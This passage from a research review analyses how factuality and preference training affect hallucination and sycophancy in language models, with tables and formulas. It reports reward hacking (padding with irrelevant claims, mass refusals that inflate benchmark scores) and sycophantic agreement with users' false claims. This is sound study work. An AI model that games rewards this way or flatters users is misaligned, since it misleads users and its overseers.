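The number of false claims fell in every row, but the number of true claims also fell in five of the six. For biographies, the drop in false claims is well worth the loss of true ones, because most of the models' claims had been false. But in answers based on a supplied document, where at least 84% of claims were already true, the models made about half as many true claims and one or two fewer false ones.

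The penalty was too weak to encourage detail except where the model was already very reliable. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, going from three claims to ten lowers the expected reward by 0.26 but reduces the penalty by at most 0.2. If the chance is 1%, the same expansion lowers the expected reward by only 0.07, so the longer answer scores higher overall.

Wang and colleagues tried two replacements. In the first, a language model judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one, with instructions to ignore accuracy. Claim counts barely rose, and the researchers suspect that the judge still preferred short, accurate answers to long ones full of hallucinations. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. It produced longer answers, but they were the least accurate on all three tests. Wang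 and colleagues conclude that neither replacement resolves the trade-off.

Their headline scores may also overstate the gains in factuality. The share of Qwen's biographies without a false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but this measure counts a refusal as a success. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography questions.

The model's refusals also depended on an instruction in the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

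### Changing when and how much an error costs

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describe a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. They call the two shortcuts conservatism and dilution, and they changed the factuality penalty to block both. Their reward is

R = R_task + λ(R_task) · R_fact.

R_task runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer meets a list of medical criteria. R_fact is the negative of the weighted share of claims that a checker with a search engine either refuted or could neither confirm nor refute.

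To prevent dilution, a program merges claims with the same meaning, so repeating a safe fact adds no reward. Each remaining claim gets a weight equal to its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. Dou and colleagues intend the weights to penalize errors in core statements more than errors in marginal ones. But a claim will usually be most similar to the sentence it came from, whether that sentence gives a diagnosis or something irrelevant. Merging should stop repetition, but the weights probably do little to prevent padding with new facts.

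To keep the model from becoming too conservative, the multiplier λ increases the penalty gradually as R_task rises. It is close to 0 when R_task is below 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and close to 1 above 0.95. The model can therefore learn to give good answers before it is penalized much for errors.

When an answer has many errors, this gate can lower its total reward for having a higher R_task. If 30% of an answer's weighted claims fail the check, the total reward is 0.75 when R_task is 0.75 but only 0.65 when R_task is 0.95. At the model's actual error rate of about 8%, the answer with the higher R_task still earns more (0.87).

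In the developer's own tests, the method roughly halved hallucinations. The share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of unsettled claims fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against written criteria, fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. The hallucination test used a stricter version of the checker that supplied the reward, so an independent checker might find a smaller improvement.

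Dou and colleagues also probed the model's knowledge to check whether its false claims matched what it believed. After training, 44.9% did, a higher share than before. The researchers describe the remaining hallucinations as predominantly honest errors, but more than half of the false claims still differed at least partly from what the model seemed to know.

### Protecting creative writing

Training against hallucination can also damage skills that have little to do with facts. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for faithfulness to a source, a reward for writing quality, or both. The first two score columns show how often the model's summaries and answers contained hallucinations, and the last two show its scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user prompts.

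| Training | Summaries | Answers from documents | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Training with the faithfulness reward alone nearly eliminated hallucinated summaries, but it cut the creative-writing score by over 40% and the score on hard prompts by more than half. It also made the model's answers shorter. Training with the writing reward alone more than tripled the rate of hallucinated summaries.

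HARPO gives an answer the writing reward only if the reward model finds no hallucination in it, and shifts the mix of tasks during training from 95% creative writing to 5%. Most of the benefit for summaries seems to come from the changing task mix. With the same reward rule but a fixed mix, 4.1% of summaries contained hallucinations, no better than with averaging the two rewards. The tasks practised last seem to influence the model most. When Yu and colleagues reversed the schedule and finished with creative writing, the hallucination rate was 9.6%, higher than before training, and the writing score rose to 34.3.

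These hallucination rates are probably too low, because the same reward model was used for both training and the final evaluation. It detected only 61% of the human-labelled RAGTruth summaries that contained hallucinations. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

### Rewards that ask only for coverage

Some rewards have the opposite fault. In rubric-based training, a rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and the reward is the weighted share of the list that the answer covers, so nothing discourages extra material. Dou and colleagues saw this in their previous medical model, which kept adding rarer clinical details to gain the last few points and hallucinated more.

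Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a coverage reward. Its answers became more complete but longer and less accurate, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's answers in 10.6% of comparisons.

The proposed remedy, FORK, adds a precision term that counts a sentence only if it is correct and necessary. A language model matches the answer's sentences to the rubric's items. Each item has one credit, which the matching sentences share, so four sentences that make the same point get a quarter each. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of this precision and the coverage.

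Suppose an answer has ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, and covers 60% of the rubric. With equal weights, its FORK reward is 0.69. If the model adds ten sentences, two of them necessary and correct, coverage rises to 70%, but precision falls from 80% to 50% and the FORK reward falls to 0.58. A reward for coverage alone would rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

With FORK, the model won 68.0% of the medical comparisons. On HealthBench, which it hadn't trained on, it won 74.1%, compared with 22.1% for the coverage reward. Its answers had similar coverage to those from the coverage reward but were about 2.6 times shorter. These win rates show which answers were preferred, not whether they were true. The method's weak point was judging which sentences were necessary. The graders that Ryu and colleagues considered for training agreed only moderately with stronger models on this.

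### Rebuilding five methods

All of these results come from the teams that designed the rewards. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, by Amatya, Setty and colleagues, is an independent test of five methods:

- **FLAME** fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions, then applies DPO to pairs ranked by precision.
- **FactAlign** labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, and trains on those labels without pairing them.
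- **KnowRL** applies GRPO to short questions with a ternary reward, plus rewards for format and for true facts in the reasoning.
- **FactGRPO** is the method of Chen and colleagues.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and trains with PPO.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each result in its original setting, and none held up completely. FLAME improved the factuality of biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The finding that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up, with a win rate of 37.7% instead of 51.2%. The released FactAlign model beat the model it started from by 2.7 points on a combined score for precision and detail. When the team used the method to train a smaller model, without the general data included in the original training, the score fell by 2.6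 points.

The gain reported in KnowRL can be reproduced, but it is misleading. The released model's score on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, slightly more than the paper reported. That score excludes questions the model refused to answer, and refusals rose from 10% to 93% of questions. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

FactGRPO raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other factual instructions, compared with gains of 21.2 and 19.5 in the original paper. It also reduced the number of true claims. FAITH gained 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the closest published version, and it never refused a question.

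### The same model and the same tests

The team then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on the same questions. In the last column of the table, irrelevant claims count as unsupported even if they are true.

| Training | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
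| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method was significantly better than the original model overall. Two gains on long answers were significant, both after irrelevant claims were removed. One of these, FAITH's precision on biographies, is an artefact, because its average biography fell from 274 words to three and contained 0.4 supported claims.

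The other is a gain of 0.017 for FactGRPO on F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and a rough measure of recall. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims in a pool of models' answers, so adding a model to the pool can change every model's score. The team had set K at 20 for biographies. When they added the final FactGRPO model to the pool, K rose to 23 and the gain was no longer significant.

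Some of the losses are much larger. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points and FAITH about 25. On SimpleQA, the original model declined 81% of the questions, while FactGRPO declined 41% and FAITH none. Both gave slightly more correct answers as a result, but FactGRPO's wrong answers more than tripled, and FAITH got 95% of the questions wrong.

These losses came from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the FactGRPO model already scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and the FAITH model 16.5%. FAITH's fine-tuning data consist of very short answers, which explains the one-word replies. For every method with a separate supervised stage, the later training changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points.

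### Counting claims that nobody asked for

Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other factual instructions, for every model that answered at length. In one extreme case, an early FactGRPO model trained without the relevance term was asked to describe Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It said it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do, but the answer still received 0.93 from the precision term.

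Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they show that the FactGRPO reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims. Their evidence that training taught the model to add these claims is weaker. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant claims, which is at the low end of the range for methods that give long answers. The original model also lost 7 points on biographies when the team removed irrelevant claims. But FactGRPO lost slightly more than the original model on the other instructions, about 15 points compared with 13.

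These metrics have other weaknesses besides relevance. VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims, and it counted "was a community leader" twice for the same person. When the team ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half of the time. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and put FactGRPO significantly ahead of the original model. On TruthfulQA, replacing the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts, although the large losses remained. These choices affected the scores more than most of the training did.

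Two authors also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct for about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the models' true precision is probably higher than the table shows. The relevance filter was correct for about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the loss of 4 to 15 points is an upper limit.

### How much the failed reproduction proves

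The common test was much smaller than the original experiments. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once and trained only adapters, which add a small number of new parameters to a frozen model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its average reward hardly rose, so the result is weak evidence of what full training would do.

FLAME was at a different disadvantage in the common test. It depends on training a model on its own answers, but the fine-tuning data came from Llama-2-70B and from people. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that fine-tuning on unfamiliar text of this kind can itself encourage hallucination.

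The short training run can't explain everything, though. Chen and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning alone raised FactGRPO's precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. With the same base model and the released fine-tuning data, Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% before fine-tuning and 35.3% after. Their starting score was 9 points higher than Chen and colleagues' starting score, so the two evaluations clearly differ. That 9-point gap is nearly as large as the gain Chen and colleagues reported.

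Amatya and colleagues asked all five teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released code, but had heard back only from the FAITH team when they wrote their paper. The FAITH team supplied missing data for the method's last stage, which corrects answers with retrieved text, and confirmed that they had lost one of the configurations. The rebuilt version left that stage out. The published gain for the complete system was about 10 points, compared with 1.2 without that stage, so most of FAITH's reported improvement came from retrieval rather than reinforcement learning.

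## Does training on human approval cause sycophancy?

If a user writes, "I think Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910. Why did she get it?", a sycophantic answer accepts the wrong year instead of correcting it. The usual explanation is that human raters like responses that agree with the user, so the reward model learns to favour agreement and training makes it more common. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case. Approval-based training can make false answers more convincing, so it may well encourage agreement too. However, recent studies of open models suggest that much of their sycophancy appears before any preference training.

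### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the classic evidence for the usual explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic. For example, when a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

They then looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where a rater had chosen the better response. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the response matched the user's views. A regression used these comparisons to predict the raters' choices. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

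Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Optimising against the reward model used for Claude 2 had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses per prompt from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score. This made the responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work the user liked. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

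The reward model's preference for agreement also depended on whether the correction explained the mistake. When users stated a misconception, the model scored a persuasive confirmation above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the confirmation below a correction with an explanation, and even for the hardest misconceptions it scored the confirmation higher only 45% of the time.

### When training amplifies agreement

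Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove what determines the direction of the change. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. From the formula for the optimal policy, they derive

change in agreement = Cov( A, e^(r/β) ) / Z,

where the covariance is over responses from the starting model and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the same responses. Here β is the KL coefficient, as before, although Shapira and colleagues use the letter for its inverse. Agreement becomes more common if the starting model's agreeing responses tend to be its high-scoring ones. If a share p of its responses agree, the formula becomes

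change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over correcting ones.

Suppose a policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/0.5) = e, or about 2.7. The odds go from 0.43 to 1.16, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. If the policy had agreed 2% of the time, the same reward would raise agreement to only about 5%. A model that already corrects the false belief reliably therefore has some protection against a biased reward.

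In practice, rewards vary among agreeing responses and among correcting ones. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than correcting ones (the mean-gap condition) and falls if they have a lower one.

With a smaller β, a few very high scores can matter more than the mean. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.2, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 1, which gives agreeing answers a lower mean of 0.1. If 30% of answers agree before training, that share falls to 29% with β at 1. With β at 0.2, it rises from 30% to 71%, because training strongly favours the few agreeing answers that score 1.

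If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the mean gap comes from their preferences and equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A 56% preference, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, gives a gap of 0.24. That gap would raise agreement from 30% to 41% if β is 0.5, or to 83% if β is 0.1. As with the bias towards a confident tone, a weak preference can have a large effect if the KL penalty is also weak.

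Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. For each of a set of questions containing a user's mistake, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers also sampled several responses from another model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

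The same result means the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The percentages are only a rough guide to real training, because the theorem concerns responses the starting model would write by itself, not responses written on instruction.

### A penalty that cancels the drift

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement with false beliefs from rising. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief, where

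λ = max( 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) ).

In the example above, λ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and keeps agreement at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. If the reward already favours correction, λ is 0 and nothing changes.

The penalty leaves the original 30% in place, so it can't remove sycophancy from earlier training. It also requires a program that detects both false beliefs and agreement with them. If the program misclassifies a true belief as false, the penalty discourages the model from confirming something correct. The model may also learn to agree in ways that the program misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score when choosing among sampled responses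 reduced sycophancy.

### Raters often prefer agreement when the user is right

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons between responses, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. In the table, the margin is how often people preferred the response that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

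| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed less | Margin | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, most of the preference for agreement seems legitimate. The preference in Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its users favoured agreement most strongly when their moral claims, including judgements about other people, were invalid. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena users do. But the datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses.

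Training on human approval can cause sycophancy even when the raters' preferences are legitimate. If most of the claims in a dataset are true, a reward model can predict the raters' choices fairly well by rewarding agreement, and it may then reward agreement with false claims too.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the risk of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Llama model against AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising these values made the model agree inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

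### Sycophancy at each stage of training

The strongest case against blaming preference training comes from models whose developers published a copy after every stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three of them in three ways:

- **Pushback:** how often the model abandons a correct answer after a series of increasingly forceful objections.
- **Opinion:** how often it sides with the user's stated view on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% is neutral.
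- **Social:** how often it validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise when discussing personal problems.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
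| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others.

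The 92% figure includes the sycophancy measured in the pretrained model, so it sometimes understates the effect of preference tuning. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference tuning, and preference tuning contributed 7.2 of those points (36%). Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect on that score and accounted for nearly all of the increase on the social test.

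The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came during verifiable-reward training, which uses neither kind of human example. OLMo 3's opinion score rose 11.7 points in this final stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%. Tülu 3's score rose only 1.5 points in the same kind of stage, so this training doesn't always raise the score so much, and we can't tell from the scores alone what caused the increase in OLMo 3.

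Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a direction inside the model associated with sycophancy. Preference data and fine-tuning data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. These results show what the models were exposed to, but not whether that exposure caused sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen responses also activated the direction more than the rejected ones, as the usual explanation would predict.

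Human approval may also have influenced these models indirectly. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already gone through preference training. Supervised fine-tuning could have passed on their sycophancy.

### Preference data without human raters

The preference data for at least two of these models did not consist of ordinary human ratings, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the other pairs, and a GPT judge also chose between the responses for Tülu 3. The stage-by-stage results are therefore much better evidence about preference tuning as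 a method than about the effect of human approval.

Preference tuning sometimes made models much more sycophantic, even without human raters. Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of their models answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a message such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards, while Tülu 3's rate fell slightly. In Yang and colleagues' pushback test, OLMo 3's rate also rose and Tülu 3's also fell, but OLMo 3's increase was only 3.3 points. That test used repeated objections, and OLMo 3 gave in 60.5% of the time even before DPO, which may have left less room for an increase.

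OLMo 3's preference data did not appear to favor sycophantic responses. About 6% of chosen responses agreed with a view expressed in the prompt, as did about 6% of rejected responses. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the difference between the two models that wrote the responses. DPO's implied reward is a log-ratio of probabilities. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

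log( probability under the first model / probability under the second ).

This implied reward also applies to situations that never appear in the data. Qwen3-32B gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the reward favours giving in, even though few of the training conversations contain pushback. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% for the original order. Across 15 pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

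Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses also made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, though by less than half as much as DPO did. This supports the suggestion that fine-tuning data can pass on another model's sycophancy.

These results are consistent with the theorem by Shapira and colleagues. A search of the training pairs finds no preference for false agreement, but the theorem depends on how the reward scores responses in the conversations where researchers measure sycophancy. In those conversations, the implied reward is higher for responses that give in to the user.

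### Deferring to a claim and backing down

The studies also disagree because they measure different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied reward hacking in vision-language models) separate two of them in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. One is deferring to a wrong claim that appears alongside the question, and the other is backing down from a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions.

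For the first behaviour, they compared the model's initial lead for its own answer over the user's with how much the user's claim reduced that lead, both in log-odds. Suppose a model's lead for 1911 over 1910 is 3, and the user's guess of 1910 reduces it by 2. The model still answers 1911, but a model with an initial lead of 1 would switch to 1910 after the same reduction. A low rate of changed answers can therefore result from large initial leads, even if the user's claims reduce them just as much.

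Every pretrained model already deferred to claims, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources. But part of the effect isn't deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement.

The tendency to back down appeared mainly after pretraining. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pretrained models available for testing mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up more correct answers than its pretrained counterpart at the same level of firmness. Tülu 3 backed down most after supervised fine-tuning and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 backed down more after each stage.

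Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found high pushback scores in pretrained models. Their test used free-form answers and several new arguments, whereas Yao and colleagues used a single objection with no argument and took the model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to each option. Pretrained models often handle conversations badly, so the test format can greatly affect the results.

Evidence on the first behaviour also conflicts. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained models and their post-trained versions with misleading cues, such as a user's guess or a wrong worked example. Four of the pretrained models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as many times as their post-trained versions did. The fifth, Qwen2.5, switched more often before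 post-training than after.

These figures are counts, not rates, and a pretrained model that answered fewer questions correctly had fewer chances to switch. Gupta and colleagues also compared only the pretrained and final versions, so their results can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning.

### A real mechanism with a small average effect

The theory and the stage-by-stage measurements are compatible. Shapira and colleagues explain how a biased reward changes a policy, while Yang and colleagues measure how much three models changed. The change can be small if the reward's bias is weak, the KL penalty is strong, or effects on different prompts cancel out.

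Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on about 35% of prompts. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on 35% of prompts and 0.5 lower on the other 65%. If the policy starts at 30% agreement on every prompt and β is 0.5, agreement rises to 54% on the first group and falls to 14% on the second. The average falls slightly, to 28%, so a benchmark that reports only the average would miss that sycophancy has become much worse on the first group.

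Training on human approval is therefore a plausible cause of sycophancy, but not a necessary one, and supervised fine-tuning deserves at least as much attention in these open models. It is less clear how much human ratings add, because none of these studies tested that directly. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on human comparisons, after removing the preference for false agreement from one copy's data. The closest evidence comes from measurements during Claude 2's training, where some forms of sycophancy increased but were already present at the start.

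## Does training against hallucination change sycophancy, and the reverse?

Researchers could test the effect on sycophancy directly by training one copy of a model against one specific kind of hallucination, such as confident fabrication. They would give a second copy sham training, with the same prompts and number of updates but with the rewards shuffled among the responses so that they carry no information. They would measure sycophancy in both copies before and after training. If it changed more in the first copy, the factuality reward caused the difference. For the reverse test, they would train against sycophancy and count hallucinations.

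Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how training against hallucination changes sycophancy, although a factuality paper could have such a result in an appendix. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from studies of model internals, training for other traits, and training against sycophancy.

A direct test could also mislead if it used the wrong measure. Many sycophancy tests count how often a model abandons a correct answer. Suppose a model answers 600 questions correctly and gives in to pushback on 180 of them, a rate of 30%. After training with a ternary reward, it declines the 200 questions it was least sure of, including 100 of the 180 where it used to give in. It now gives in on 80 of the remaining 400, or 20%, even though it handles pushback exactly as before on every question it still answers. A fair comparison needs a fixed set of questions that both versions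 of the model answer correctly.

The measured change in sycophancy also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose sharply during verifiable-reward training, which is only distantly related to factuality training. Blank and colleagues found that how often the model gave in to pushback stayed about the same during that training.

### What the theory predicts

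The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived to explain how approval rewards favour agreement applies to any reward. Under a factuality reward, agreeing with a false belief should score lower and so become less common. Suppose a response makes ten claims and the reward is the share that are true. Accepting the user's wrong year for Curie's prize makes one claim false, which lowers the reward by 0.1. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(−1), or 0.37, so a policy that agreed 30% of the time would then agree about 14% of the time.

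A faithfulness reward could instead increase sycophancy. If the checker treats the whole prompt as the source, a response that corrects the user's mistaken year loses 0.1 for contradicting the source. With the same numbers, agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. The designer can avoid this by telling the checker to compare claims only with the supplied document.

Both calculations assume that the training prompts contain users' mistakes. Most factuality training uses plain questions, which contain no claim for the model to agree with. With such prompts, any effect on sycophancy has to come through the parameters that the two behaviours share, and the formula can't predict its direction.

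### Shared components

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the attention heads that respond most strongly when a user proposes a wrong answer instead of a right one with those that respond most strongly when the model reads a false statement instead of a true one. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In twelve open models, 40% to 87% of the most responsive heads were the same in both cases.

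These heads seem to control deference more than knowledge. When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). In Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, silencing the shared heads instead lowered agreement by 61 percentage points.

Ordinary post-training can also raise or lower sycophancy while the overlap persists. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same pretrained weights, but sycophancy fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 went from 57 to 51. When other developers turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B with DPO, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the two rankings of heads stayed at about 0.85.

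Some geometry shows why sharing doesn't settle the direction. Suppose one direction in the network's activations corresponds to hallucination and another to sycophancy, with an angle θ between them. Training moves the activations by a along the hallucination direction and by b along the part of the sycophancy direction that is perpendicular to it. The change in sycophancy is

a · cos θ + b · sin θ.

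If cos θ is 0.5 and training only reduces hallucination (a = −1, b = 0), sycophancy falls by 0.5. If the training also moves the activations by b = 1, hallucination still falls by 1, but sycophancy rises by about 0.37. The overlap between the directions determines only the part of the change in sycophancy that comes from a.

Pandey's experiments also leave out confident fabrication, an important kind of hallucination. The paper calls the model's response to false statements "lying", but in that test the model only reads a statement about a fact it may well know and doesn't invent anything. Confident fabrication often happens because the model doesn't know the fact, and then there may be no internal signal that the answer is wrong. A reward that teaches a model to admit ignorance could therefore leave this circuit unchanged. Sycophancy about opinions may also be separate, since it used many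 of the same heads but a nearly perpendicular direction.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a more general way to find such directions. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, average the activations in each case, and take the difference. Adding that difference to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait. The method works in principle for any trait a judge can score, including a tendency to invent facts.

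Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted persona vectors from OLMo 3 at 17 points in pretraining. They could extract a sycophancy vector after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still made the finished model more sycophantic. The direction is therefore already present when later training begins. The study covered evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, but not hallucination, so it does not show that any reward affecting the model's "character" will change sycophancy.

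The strength of a vector is also a poor guide to behaviour. Sycophancy vectors had less effect on OLMo 3 after DPO than before it, yet in Blank and colleagues' test the model gave in to pushback far more often after the same stage. The vector study scored the tone of answers to neutral questions, while Blank and colleagues counted abandoned answers. Even so, a researcher who looked only at the vector would have expected the opposite result. Fine-tuning a model on data that induces one trait, then measuring the other, would be better evidence than comparing vectors. It would still only show the effect of adding a fault through training, and removing one with a reward may not have the opposite effect.

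### Anti-sycophancy training with a sham control

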